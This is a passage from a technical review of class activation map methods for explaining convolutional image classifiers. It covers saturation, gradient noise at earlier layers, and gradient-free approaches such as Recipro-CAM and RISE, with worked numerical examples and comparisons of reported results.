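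For a GAP-linear head, the derivative of the class score at the last feature maps is a fixed fraction of the classifier weight, so it can't saturate. If the derivative is zero, so is the weight, and the channel has no effect on the score. The standard argument therefore doesn't apply to class scores in ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet or EfficientNet-B0 at this layer.

Some papers that rely on the saturation argument also contain the counterargument. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, write that saturation makes gradients diminish and causes Grad-CAM to miss relevant regions. They later note that most leading architectures have few nonlinear operations after the last convolutional layer (as in the VGG family) or none (as in the ResNet family).

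Cai points out that normalization and a ReLU usually come between the last convolutional layer and the pooling. Selecting the convolution itself in a ResNet therefore puts that ReLU into the head, and the gradient is zero wherever the ReLU is inactive.

Heads with hidden layers can saturate, but ReLU has no upper limit, so an active unit keeps rising with its input. For the score to level off, a channel must switch off a hidden unit that counts against the class. This can also happen in part:

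$$S = F - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - F)$$

At $F = 2$ the score is 2 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation gives 2. Removing the channel lowers the score to −2, a drop of 4, because the channel also suppressed the opposing unit. The heads of VGG-16 and MobileNetV3 could contain such units.

The max pooling in VGG-16 can cause the opposite error. If a block contains the values 5 and 4.9, the larger cell has a derivative of 1, but removing it lowers the pooled value by only 0.1.

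Normalization after pooling can also saturate. Dividing $F_1$ by the length of the vector $(F_1, F_2)$ gives 0.995 at (10, 1), and the derivative with respect to $F_1$ is only about 0.001, even though removing the first channel would reduce the value to 0. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that including the normalization reduces the weight of dominant channels. The effect should be weak in ConvNeXt, which has 768 channels, unless one channel is much stronger than the rest.

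### Class score or probability

Softmax is the most obvious source of saturated gradients in an image classifier, but it matters only if the gradient is taken of the probability. For Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues use the gradient of the class score, before softmax. Wang and colleagues define the output as a probability and then describe Grad-CAM as the gradient of that output, which makes saturation seem more general than it is.

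For two classes, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p_1}{\partial A_k(i,j)} = p_1 p_2\left(\frac{\partial S_1}{\partial A_k(i,j)} - \frac{\partial S_2}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\right)$$

The factor $p_1 p_2$ is 0.25 at $p_1 = 0.5$, 0.09 at $p_1 = 0.9$ and about 0.001 at $p_1 = 0.999$, so the gradient almost disappears when the prediction is confident. However, the factor is the same for every cell of every channel, so scaling cancels it. In exact arithmetic, the heatmap at $p_1 = 0.999$ would be as clear as the one at $p_1 = 0.5$.

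However, computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to exactly 1, so $1 - p_1$ becomes 0. To avoid division by zero, software may also add a small constant to the denominator when it scales the map. If the constant is 10⁻⁷ and the map's maximum is 10⁻¹⁵, the scaled map looks blank.

In one such case from Cai, ResNet-18 gives a photograph of an axolotl, a type of salamander, a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ for the correct class. Grad-CAM highlights the animal when applied to the class score but not when applied to the probability. Cai attributes the failure to vanishing gradients, but scaling would undo a uniform shrinkage, so the cause must lie in the numerical details.

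#### What the probability map shows

Even without rounding, the two maps differ, because the probability map is a contrast between classes. Cai proves this for any number of classes. With $E_c$ for the Grad-CAM map of the class score before the ReLU, the map of the probability is

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c\sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

Dividing by $p_c(1 - p_c)$ doesn't change the scaled heatmap. The result is the target class's map minus a weighted average of the other classes' maps, in which more probable classes have larger weights.

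Suppose one channel responds to fur and another to stripes, with weights of 3 and 1 for "tiger cat" and 3 and −1 for "boxer", a breed of dog. The class score map for "tiger cat" mostly highlights fur, including the dog's if both animals are in the picture. In the probability map, the fur weights cancel and only stripes remain. Cai found a similar pattern in a real photograph of both animals. With "tiger cat" as the target, the class score map highlighted the boxer, but the probability map did not.

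Neither map is wrong, because fur did raise the cat score, but fur doesn't explain why the network would choose "cat" over "dog". Finer-CAM, one of the methods in the review by Eshghi and colleagues, explains the difference between the scores of two similar classes.

A network that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class often uses a sigmoid instead of softmax. The derivative of a class's probability is then $p_c(1 - p_c)$ times the derivative of its score, with no other classes involved. Apart from rounding, the heatmaps computed from the probability and from the score are identical.

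#### ReST

To get the contrast without the numerical problem, Cai proposes a target called ReST, for Residual Softmax Target-Class. It adds the class score to the logarithm of the probability:

$$U = S_c + \ln p_c, \qquad E_c^{\text{ReST}} = E_c + \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

The first term keeps the map from vanishing, but the amount of contrast now depends on the network's confidence. The table shows the channel weights in the cat and dog example.

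| Probability of "tiger cat" | Class score: fur, stripes | Probability, after scaling: fur, stripes | ReST: fur, stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3, 1 | 0, 1 | 3, 1.002 |
| 0.5 | 3, 1 | 0, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 0.01 | 3, 1 | 0, 1 | 3, 2.98 |

For a confident prediction, ReST is almost the same as the class score. It provides a strong contrast only when the user asks about an unlikely class, and even then it doesn't remove the fur.

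Cai compared the three targets with Grad-CAM on ResNet-18. When the network saw only the highlighted part of each image, its probability for the predicted class fell by an average of 30.2% with the class score, 32.6% with the probability and 18.7% with ReST. On a combined measure that also rewards compact and consistent maps, the class score did slightly better than ReST (77.8 versus 77.2).

The large gain on the first test is surprising because ReST is so close to the class score for confident predictions. ReST's maps contained more heat, which leaves more of the image visible and makes that test easier. The ReST figures are also identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for ShapleyCAM instead of Grad-CAM, though the two methods differ by only about 0.1 points here.

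### Integrated Grad-CAM

Integrated gradients assigns importance to a network's inputs and does not produce channel weights. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization*, a 2022 paper, presents Integrated Grad-CAM as a way to combine its treatment of saturation with Grad-CAM's use of feature maps. Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Integrated Grad-CAM*. They take a black image as the baseline, brighten it in steps until it becomes the actual image, and compute a map at each step. Let $A_k(t)$ be the feature map at brightness $t$ and $\alpha_k^c(t)$ the Grad-CAM weight there. Then

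$$H_c = \int_0^1 \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c(t)\,\big[A_k(t) - A_k(0)\big]\Big)\,dt$$

In practice, the software averages the maps from a limited number of steps. Sattarzadeh and colleagues used 50 steps and found little difference between 20 and 200. With 20 steps, processing an image took 54.8 milliseconds on their graphics processor, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM.

The formula recovers saturated channels but still underrates them. If each channel in the three-channel example grows in proportion to the brightness, the first two have a gradient of 1 until $t = 0.5$ and 0 afterwards, so each receives $\int_0^{0.5} t\,dt = 0.125$. The third receives $0.1\int_0^1 t\,dt = 0.05$. The first channel therefore receives 2.5 times as much as the third, compared with 5 times as much under integrated gradients.

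The formula multiplies each weight by the total growth of the feature map up to that point, whereas an exact path integral would use only the growth during the current step. Later steps therefore count for more, but a saturated channel has already lost its gradient by then. Because of this weighting and the ReLU inside the integral, the finished map doesn't in general add up to the change in the score.

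*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) discusses how saturation affects path integrals themselves. If both channels in the two-channel example end at 12 instead of 1, their sum reaches the ceiling at $t = 1/24$. Twenty evenly spaced steps, starting at 0.05, would all fall after the rise, where the gradients are zero. With fifty steps, two would fall within the rise.

With a black baseline, a cell that depends only on black pixels has the same value at every brightness, so the method gives it no heat even if the network relies on the object being black.

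The reported gains over Grad-CAM are small. On photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, the share of heat inside the annotated object rose from 55.4% to 55.9% for VGG-16 and from 60.1% to 60.4% for ResNet-50. In a standard ResNet, the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps before pooling is the same at every step. If Sattarzadeh and colleagues used that layer and target, the gain for ResNet-50 would have to come from averaging the feature maps over darker copies of the image rather than from correcting saturation.

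### LIFT-CAM

DeepLIFT deals with saturation in a single backward pass. In place of the derivative of a nonlinear function, it uses the ratio of two finite changes, both measured from a reference:

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

In the two-channel example at (1, 1), the input to the ReLU, $1 - F_1 - F_2$, falls from 1 at the zero reference to −1, and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, and each channel gets 0.5, as with integrated gradients.

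LIFT-CAM, which Jung and Oh developed, applies this to the feature maps. Each channel weight is the sum of DeepLIFT's contributions $C_k(i,j)$ over all cells of the channel, with feature maps of zeros as the reference:

$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i,j} C_k(i,j), \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = S_c(A) - S_c(0)$$

The weights add up to the change in the class score and approximate Shapley values, with channels instead of positions as the players. The approximation is exact for a linear head.

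But LIFT-CAM then multiplies each feature map by the channel's whole contribution, which already includes the size of the activations. In the earlier GAP-linear example, with class weights 2 and −1 and pooled values 1 and 0.5, the LIFT-CAM weights are 2 and −0.5. The resulting map has 8 in the top left cell and −1 in the bottom right, while the exact CAM has 8 and −2, so LIFT-CAM distorts the map even though there is no saturation to correct. Dividing each weight by the sum of its channel's activations would restore the original CAM, up to a constant factor.

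The result also depends on the reference. With (1, 0) as the reference in the two-channel example, the output would be 1 at both the reference and (1, 1), so both channels would get zero. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Feature maps of zeros are a natural choice for a method that removes channels, but no ordinary photograph may produce them.

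Sundararajan and colleagues raise a different objection to DeepLIFT. It may give different explanations for two networks that produce the same output for every input but compute it through different intermediate steps. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because it uses ordinary gradients, which depend only on the function a network computes.

### ShapleyCAM

Cai's ShapleyCAM adds second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Let $X$ be the list of all values in the feature maps, $\nabla U$ the gradient of the target and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. The method computes

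$$W = \nabla U - \tfrac{1}{2}HX$$

and averages $W$ over each channel to get the channel weight. These are the weights that result from approximating the head with a quadratic function and working out the Shapley value of each position. The software can compute the product $HX$ without building the huge matrix $H$, so the method needs only one backward pass more than Grad-CAM. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it took 40 minutes with ResNet-50, compared with 30 for Grad-CAM. Nobody has to choose a baseline, though the derivation treats missing positions as zeros.

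Second derivatives help where a curve levels off gradually. For $y = 1 - e^{-F}$ at $F = 3$, the output is 0.95, but gradient times activation gives only 0.15. ShapleyCAM's weight times activation gives 0.37, which is closer but still far too low.

ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner. In the example with the ceiling, the gradient and the second derivatives are zero at (1, 1), so ShapleyCAM produces a blank map, as Grad-CAM does. If the class score is the target and the head contains only linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, the two methods are identical. ShapleyCAM differs from Grad-CAM on such networks because Cai uses ReST as the target, and the logarithm of the softmax is curved.

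The differences are correspondingly small: on ResNet-50, the combined measure rose from 78.64 to 78.77.

### Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) developed *Grad-CAM++* to address another problem. If a picture contains several objects of the same class, different feature maps may respond to each. Grad-CAM's average gives more weight to maps with more active cells. In their illustration, three maps of 80 cells each respond to parts of the object in 15, 4 and 2 cells. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts almost disappear from the heatmap.

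Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive derivatives:

$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} a_k(i,j)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\right), \qquad Y_c = \exp(S_c)$$

The coefficients $a_k(i,j)$ come from second and third derivatives, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues make easy to compute by taking the exponential of the class score. If the head is made of linear layers and ReLUs and $g$ is the derivative of the class score at a cell, the coefficient simplifies to

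$$a_k(i,j) = \frac{1}{2 + g\sum_{l,m} A_k(l,m)}$$

For a positive $g$ and non-negative activations, the coefficient is never more than 0.5. As the derivative approaches zero, so does its term in the sum, because the coefficient can't grow enough to offset this. Grad-CAM++ therefore doesn't solve saturation, as Eshghi and colleagues also conclude.

It can even introduce a ceiling where the network has none. For a GAP-linear head with a positive class weight $w$ and pooled value $F$, the total heat from a channel is proportional to

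$$\frac{wF}{2 + wF}$$

A channel that contributes 2 to the score gets 0.5, and one that contributes 200 gets 0.99. This evens out the brightness of different parts of the heatmap, as intended, but the heatmap no longer reflects how much each channel adds to the score.

### The methods on one example

The table shows how each method divides the heat in the three-channel example, where all channels equal 1 and the class score is the target. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would assign about 45%, 45% and 9% to the three channels.

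| Method | Channel 1 (%) | Channel 2 (%) | Channel 3 (%) | Computation | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 100 | one backward pass | none |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0 | 0 | 100 | one backward pass | none |
| ShapleyCAM | 0 | 0 | 100 | two backward passes | zeros, implied |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | 42 | 42 | 17 | one pass per step, 20 or more | black image |
| LIFT-CAM | 45 | 45 | 9 | one modified backward pass | feature maps of zeros |

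LIFT-CAM matches integrated gradients here because every channel has the value 1. If the third channel were 10, its contribution would rise to 1. LIFT-CAM would then multiply that contribution by the activation again, giving the channel about 91% of the heat instead of 50%.

### How often saturation happens

No one appears to have published a count of how often channels saturate at the last feature maps of trained convolutional networks. A direct test would compare the product of each channel's gradient and activation with the change in the class score when that channel is removed or added, over many images. Wang and colleagues and Cai each show a single image, while Sattarzadeh and colleagues compare finished heatmaps, which many factors besides saturation can affect.

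Jung and Oh come closest to such a test. They estimated the channels' Shapley values for VGG-16 on 500 ImageNet images and compared them with each method's weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists are proportional. Grad-CAM scored only 0.489. However, its weights measure a channel's effect per unit of activation, while Shapley values measure the channel's whole contribution, so the two would differ even in a linear network.

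The reported similarity for Ablation-CAM, 0.972, is more informative because removing a channel also measures a whole contribution. If channels often compensated for each other, as at (1, 1) in the example, removing one at a time would miss much of their importance and the similarity should be lower. It was 0.888 and 0.908 on two datasets whose pictures often contain several kinds of object, so such effects may be larger there.

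The small average remainder that Fu and colleagues measured at the last convolutional layer supports the same conclusion. In the two-channel example at (1, 1), the remainder is the entire output, so saturation of the whole score can't be typical at that layer, even in AlexNet and VGG, whose heads could saturate. Individual channels could still be saturated when the average remainder is small.

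## Noisy gradients in earlier layers

Small objects are the main reason to compute a map at an earlier layer. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues studied brain scans in which pituitary tumours covered 1.4% of the image on average. Such a tumour fills 0.9 of a cell at the last layer of their network, which has 8 × 8 cells, and 12.7 cells at an earlier layer with 30 × 30. A bilinearly enlarged heatmap peaks at the centre of a cell, so a tumour that lies between centres can't contain the peak, whatever the weights are. They estimate that a target has to span about two cells in each direction, or four in all. At the last layer, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside a pituitary tumour in only 1.3% of cases.

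Moving Grad-CAM to an earlier layer usually makes the map worse. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed this in AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets. For an image of a cat and a dog, the map from a 200-layer ResNet highlighted the animals correctly at the last group of layers but not at earlier groups, which have finer grids. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measured the decline by turning VGG-16's heatmaps into object outlines. The average overlap with the true outlines was 25.3% at the last of the network's five stages, 14.0% at the fourth and 10.1% at the first.

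Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the poor maps from earlier layers to the features. Early filters cover a small part of the image and respond to local patterns such as edges, which many classes share. Later researchers mostly blame the gradient, which they say becomes erratic as it passes back through more layers. The difference matters in practice because better channel weights can compensate for a bad gradient but can't add class information that the feature maps lack.

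### Shattered gradients

The usual reference for erratic gradients is *The Shattered Gradients Problem* by Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017). They took an untrained network with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, and computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the derivatives became what they call "shattered", meaning that they looked like white noise and the value at one input was almost no guide to the value at the next.

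A theorem in the same paper gives the rate at which this happens. As in VGG-16's head, the derivative is a sum over the paths on which every ReLU is on. Suppose that each input switches on half the units in every layer, and that any two inputs have a quarter of the units on in common. Half of the units that are on for the first input are then also on for the second, so the share of common paths halves with each layer. Different paths have uncorrelated random weights, which makes the correlation between the two gradients across $L$ layers

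$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

A residual network (ResNet) adds each layer's input to its output through a skip connection. The two inputs always share the skip path and share the other path half the time, so each layer multiplies the correlation by (1 + ½)/(1 + 1) = 3/4.

| Layers to the output | Plain network | Residual network, no batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.10 |
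| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.003 |

When a residual network uses batch normalization and multiplies each layer's contribution by a factor $\beta$, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 with $\beta = 1$.

In VGG-16, two ReLU layers lie between the last feature maps and the class scores, and eight between the third pooling layer and the scores. If the theorem applied, the correlation would be 0.25 at the last feature maps and 0.004 at the third pooling layer. But the theorem describes fully connected networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The assumption about common units also fits two unrelated photographs better than two nearly identical ones, which would share far more active units.

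A shattered gradient can give a channel a large weight with the wrong sign, whereas saturation makes the gradient too small and gives the channel too little weight. In the plain network of the theorem, the variance of the gradient stays at 1 at every depth while the correlation collapses. Similarly, the function $x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ stays within 0.1 of the line $y = x$, but its derivative can go from −9 to 11 when $x$ changes by about 0.03.

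### From noisy derivatives to noisy weights

Grad-CAM computes exact derivatives for a given image, and "noise" here means that those derivatives would be different for a nearly identical image. Suppose every derivative in a channel is the sum of a common value of 0.01 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over a 28 × 28 map keeps the 0.01 and reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/28, or about 0.036. The channel weight is then mostly noise, and its sign is wrong about 39% of the time.

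Averaging over a larger map removes more noise. On a 7 × 7 map, the remaining noise would be 1/7, or about 0.14. The finer grid of an earlier layer therefore helps reduce noise, and the weights get noisier only if the common value shrinks faster than the averaged noise.

A channel weight can also fail at an earlier layer when the gradients are not noisy. Suppose an edge filter responds to both the outline of a bird and the branch it sits on, and in later layers the bird's edges raise the "bird" score while the branch's edges lower it. If the derivatives are 0.5 on the bird and −0.5 on the branch, they may average to about zero, leaving the channel with no useful weight even if the derivatives are the same for every similar photograph. The same averaging error affects heads that treat positions differently, and it is probably larger at earlier layers, where one filter responds to many unrelated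 things.

### CF-CAM

One remedy is to filter the gradients before using them. He, Pan and Yao (2025), in *CF-CAM*, do this in four steps:

1. They rank the channels by the L2 norm of their activations and leave the gradients of the strongest quarter unchanged.
2. They cluster the other channels with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together and labels isolated points as noise. They discard the isolated channels.
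3. Within each cluster, they smooth the gradients across channels at each position.
4. They average each channel's gradient over its positions and pass the averages through a softmax to get the channel weights.

CF-CAM was tested on a ResNet-50 trained to detect tuberculosis, using 662 chest X-rays, about 66 of them for testing. Average drop is the percentage by which the network's probability for the class falls when its input is only the highlighted part of the image, so lower is better.

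| Method | Average drop (%) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| CF-CAM | 26.97 | 712 |
| IS-CAM | 27.09 | 175 |
| Ablation-CAM | 27.11 | 8,783 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 27.36 | 15 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 29.85 | 14 |

The paper's text gives CF-CAM's average drop as 26.47%. Either way, its lead over IS-CAM, a faster relative of Score-CAM, is too small to mean much on 66 images. CF-CAM also had the best results when He and colleagues removed or restored pixels step by step, but they didn't compare it with plain Grad-CAM there.

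A second test does include plain Grad-CAM. It added random noise to the gradients and compared the heatmaps before and after, with a score of 1 meaning identical. Grad-CAM scored around 0.2, and CF-CAM scored highest at every noise level. However, a method that ignored the gradients would score 1, and CF-CAM may come close to ignoring them. In a standard ResNet, the derivative of the class score with respect to the last feature maps is a classifier weight divided by 49. With classifier weights of ±0.05, the averages in step 4 would be about ±0.001, and their exponentials would lie between 0.999 and 1.001. The softmax would then give every remaining channel nearly the same positive weight, whatever the class.

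All these tests used the last convolutional layer, where a ResNet has little gradient noise to remove, so they don't show whether the filtering helps at earlier layers. He and colleagues warn that the clustering may be sensitive to its settings.

### Relevance-CAM

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, keep one weight per channel but replace the derivatives with layer-wise relevance propagation. This procedure starts from values at the output, called relevance, and passes them back one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

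$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,w_{i'j}^{+}}\,R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of input $i$, and $w_{ij}^{+}$ is its weight to unit $j$, or zero if that weight is negative. If a unit has inputs of 1, 3 and 2 with weights of 2, 1 and −1, the contributions are 2, 3 and 0, so a relevance of 10 splits into 4, 6 and 0.

At the output, the target class starts with relevance equal to its score $S_c$, and each of the other $N - 1$ classes starts with $-S_c/(N-1)$. A channel that receives the same share from every class therefore ends up with zero relevance. Each channel's weight is the sum of its relevance over all positions in the feature map.

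Relevance changes more smoothly than a gradient. When a ReLU unit switches off, the derivative through it jumps to zero, but its share of the relevance has already shrunk along with its activation. Lee and colleagues attribute gradient noise to saturated activation functions, whereas Balduzzi and colleagues treat gradient shattering as a separate problem.

The tests used a ResNet-50 and 2,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object's box, divided by the area they cover together. For average drop, the network received only the half of each photograph's pixels with the highest heatmap values.

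| Method | Overlap, 56 × 56 cells | Overlap, 28 × 28 | Overlap, 14 × 14 | Overlap, 7 × 7 | Average drop (%), 28 × 28 | Average drop (%), 7 × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 74.9 | 23.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 71.2 | 22.0 |
| Score-CAM | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 56.6 | 21.9 |
| Relevance-CAM | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 39.0 | 21.5 |

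At any layer, all four methods use the same feature maps and one weight per channel, so only the weights differ. Better weights almost doubled the overlap at 28 × 28 cells, which means poor features can't fully explain Grad-CAM's failure there.

The comparison doesn't show that gradient noise explains the rest, because relevance also differs from a gradient in other ways. It measures a whole contribution, ignores negative connections and contrasts the target with other classes. Score-CAM uses no gradients, yet its overlap fell from 0.34 to 0.21. *Relevance CAM*, the supplement to Lee, Kim and colleagues' paper, attributes this decline to Score-CAM testing each channel on its own.

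High overlap also shows only that some channels pick out the main object, not that they recognize its class. Lee and colleagues rely on examples as evidence of class information. In one photograph, Relevance-CAM separated a zebra from an elephant even in the first group of layers. They argue that this would be impossible if those layers extracted only general features, because a channel weight can't add information about location. But zebras and elephants differ in texture, and an early filter can detect stripes without being specific to zebras. In another photograph, the maps from later layers covered only a magpie, while those from the first two groups also covered its perch.

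Relevance-CAM helped much less on VGG-16. At the third pooling layer, its average drop was 72.3%, compared with 85.4% for Grad-CAM. At the last layer, both were about 23% or less. Lee and colleagues conclude that VGG-16's middle layers extract too little class-specific information.

### LayerCAM at shallow layers

LayerCAM's results on the same architecture suggest a different explanation. Jiang and colleagues weight each cell by its own positive derivative and also combine the maps from several layers into one. In *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) compared LayerCAM's single-layer maps with those of two methods that use one weight per channel. They measured average drop on VGG-16 with batch normalization after blurring the half of the pixels that each map ranked lowest.

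| Method | Weights | 14 × 14 cells | 28 × 28 | 56 × 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | one per channel, from gradients | 44.5 | 72.9 | 83.8 |
| Score-CAM | one per channel, without gradients | 32.6 | 51.2 | 57.1 |
| LayerCAM | one per cell, from gradients | 24.3 | 27.3 | 30.8 |

The gradient-free method got much worse at earlier layers, while LayerCAM, which uses the same gradients as Grad-CAM, got only slightly worse. Using one weight per channel therefore seems to hurt results at these layers more than using gradients does. Qiu and colleagues also argue that a single weight can't filter out the irrelevant parts of a feature map, though they attribute LayerCAM's smaller decline to shattered gradients.

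Dong and colleagues found a similar contrast when they combined maps from all five stages of VGG-16. The overlap with the true outlines rose from 26.1% to 30.8% for LayerCAM but fell from 25.3% to 21.6% for Grad-CAM. Setting negative derivatives to zero before averaging raised the overlap of the combined Grad-CAM map to 26.9%. On photographs of defects in industrial surfaces, this modified Grad-CAM had a higher overlap than LayerCAM, 33.0% compared with 28.9%.

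However, keeping only positive derivatives can hide noise. If the derivatives were pure noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their positive parts would average about $0.4\sigma$. LayerCAM sums over hundreds of channels, so its map would then approximate an unweighted sum of the feature maps, brighter where the gradients are larger. Such a map could cover the main object without depending on the class. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report that LayerCAM's map is largely insensitive to the classifier's weights, but they tested this only at the last layer.

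A good LayerCAM map also doesn't prove that the early features are class-specific, because derivatives at individual positions can carry location information back from later layers. Qiu and colleagues deliberately use such information in their method, FG-CAM. It computes a Grad-CAM map at the last layer, keeps the channels separate and passes their values down to finer grids with the relevance rule. At 56 × 56 cells its average drop was only 19.7%, but the class information came from the last layer.

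### Separating noise from averaging

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of averaging. On the brain scans, they combined maps from the 8 × 8 and 30 × 30 layers in two ways. Both versions simplify the gradients with a singular value decomposition, but one then reduces each channel to a single weight and the other keeps a weight for each position. Adding the finer layer changed the share of maps that peaked inside the tumour as follows:

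| Weights | 8 × 8 layer only (%) | Both layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One per channel | 20.5 | 18.7 |
| One per position | 25.8 | 43.3 |

The gradients at the finer layer evidently contained useful information about location that the single weights lost. However, the network was an EfficientNet, whose skip connections should limit gradient shattering, so the result may not carry over to a plain network such as VGG-16.

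None of these comparisons measures gradient noise itself. Lee and colleagues plot the channel weights for a photograph of a tench, and Grad-CAM's weights are spread over many more channels at the third group of layers than at the fourth. But a wide spread could also mean that many channels matter. A direct test would be to make a tiny change to a photograph, such as shifting it by one pixel, and compare each layer's derivatives in a trained network before and after. If the derivatives stayed nearly the same at the layers where Grad-CAM fails, shattering could not be the cause.

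## When no gradient can be computed

Grad-CAM requires backpropagation from the class score to the feature maps, which is sometimes impossible. The software that runs the network may be unable to compute derivatives. The network may be on someone else's server, which returns only a label or a list of probabilities. Or the network may contain steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding every activation to −1 or 1. The remedy depends on the cause, because a network exported to software that can't compute derivatives still contains its feature maps and weights, while a network on a closed server gives the user access to neither.

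### Exported networks

Developers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch, which records each operation so that it can backpropagate. They then often export the trained network to ONNX, an open file format, or to OpenVINO, Intel's software for running networks efficiently. Byun and Lee (2022) point out in *Recipro-CAM* that gradient-based methods need a trainable model, which limits their use with ONNX and OpenVINO.

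This limit is practical, since the derivatives still exist for the layers and weights in the exported file. A developer who kept the original network can run Grad-CAM on it. If the export changed the network, for instance by rounding its weights to 8-bit integers, the original network's map may not quite match the exported version.

Forward passes alone can also approximate a Grad-CAM weight if the software can run the head separately. Raising every cell of channel $k$ by a small amount $\delta$ gives

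$$\alpha_k^c \approx \frac{S_c(A_k + \delta) - S_c(A_k)}{Z\,\delta}$$

with all the other channels held fixed. VGG-16 would need 512 extra runs of its head. In a network that rounds its activations, a small $\delta$ may vanish in the rounding, and a large one no longer measures the derivative.

OpenVINO's explanation toolkit offers only gradient-free methods because the models it handles are already optimized or compiled. By default, the toolkit first tries to insert a branch into the network that outputs a heatmap along with the prediction. If that fails, it masks the input image many times and records the output. In a worked example, the toolkit explains why an exported MobileNetV3 classifies a photograph as "flat-coated retriever". It finds a suitable layer automatically and uses Recipro-CAM, which keeps one position of the feature maps at a time and records the class output.

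The original CAM would not have worked on MobileNetV3, but it works on an exported ResNet, which has a GAP-linear head. It needs neither gradients nor repeated runs. The user adds the last feature maps as an output, reads the classifier weights from the file and computes the weighted sum. For ResNet-50, that takes about 100,000 multiplications per class. CAM and Grad-CAM agree on such a head, so having no gradient does not change the map. The CAM-Visualizer in Intel's *Explainable AI Tools* displays class activation maps for OpenVINO classifiers.

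OpenVINO's toolkit also includes a method called Activation Map, which averages all channels with equal weights and so gives the same map for every class. On a network with a GAP-linear head, replacing the equal weights with those of one class would turn it into CAM.

### Closed networks and RISE

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses only a network's input images and output scores. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko tested the method on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. In one case, ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map for "sheep" highlighted the white sheep and the map for "cow" highlighted a black one, possibly because the training data contained few black sheep.

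RISE covers random parts of the image and checks which visible parts go with a high score:

1. It draws a small grid, for example 7 × 7 cells, and sets each cell to 1 with probability $p$ and to 0 otherwise.
2. It enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image by bilinear interpolation and crops it at a random offset. This gives a mask $M_i$ with soft edges.
3. It multiplies the image $I$ by the mask and records the network's output $f_c$ for the target class.
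4. After $N$ masks, it averages them, weighting each by its output.

The value at pixel $\lambda$ is

$$H_c(\lambda) = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

This estimates the average output when that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking each pixel independently because small pixel changes can shift the output erratically, and because the number of possible masks would be enormous. A 7 × 7 grid still allows about 560 trillion masks, so the method has to use a sample.

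Suppose a closed classifier outputs 0.9 when the left half of an image is visible and 0.1 otherwise, regardless of the right half. If random masks show each half independently half the time, RISE gives the left half a value of 0.9 and the right half (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, although the right half has no effect. RISE gives an irrelevant region the average output over all masks, and only min-max scaling brings that value down to zero. With 4,000 masks, the random error in the 0.5 would be about 0.01, so evidence much weaker than that would be indistinguishable from noise.

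According to OpenVINO's guide, the usual number of runs is 1,000 to 10,000 per image. The maps can locate objects about as well as those from methods that use the network's internals. When OpenVINO compared its methods with ResNet-18 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the peak of the map fell on the object in 87.0% of cases for RISE with 2,000 runs and in 89.5% for Recipro-CAM.

Some interfaces return only a label. The formula still works if $f_c$ is 1 when the masked image gets the target label and 0 otherwise, but the map is coarser. If every masked image keeps its label, the output does not show where the evidence is.

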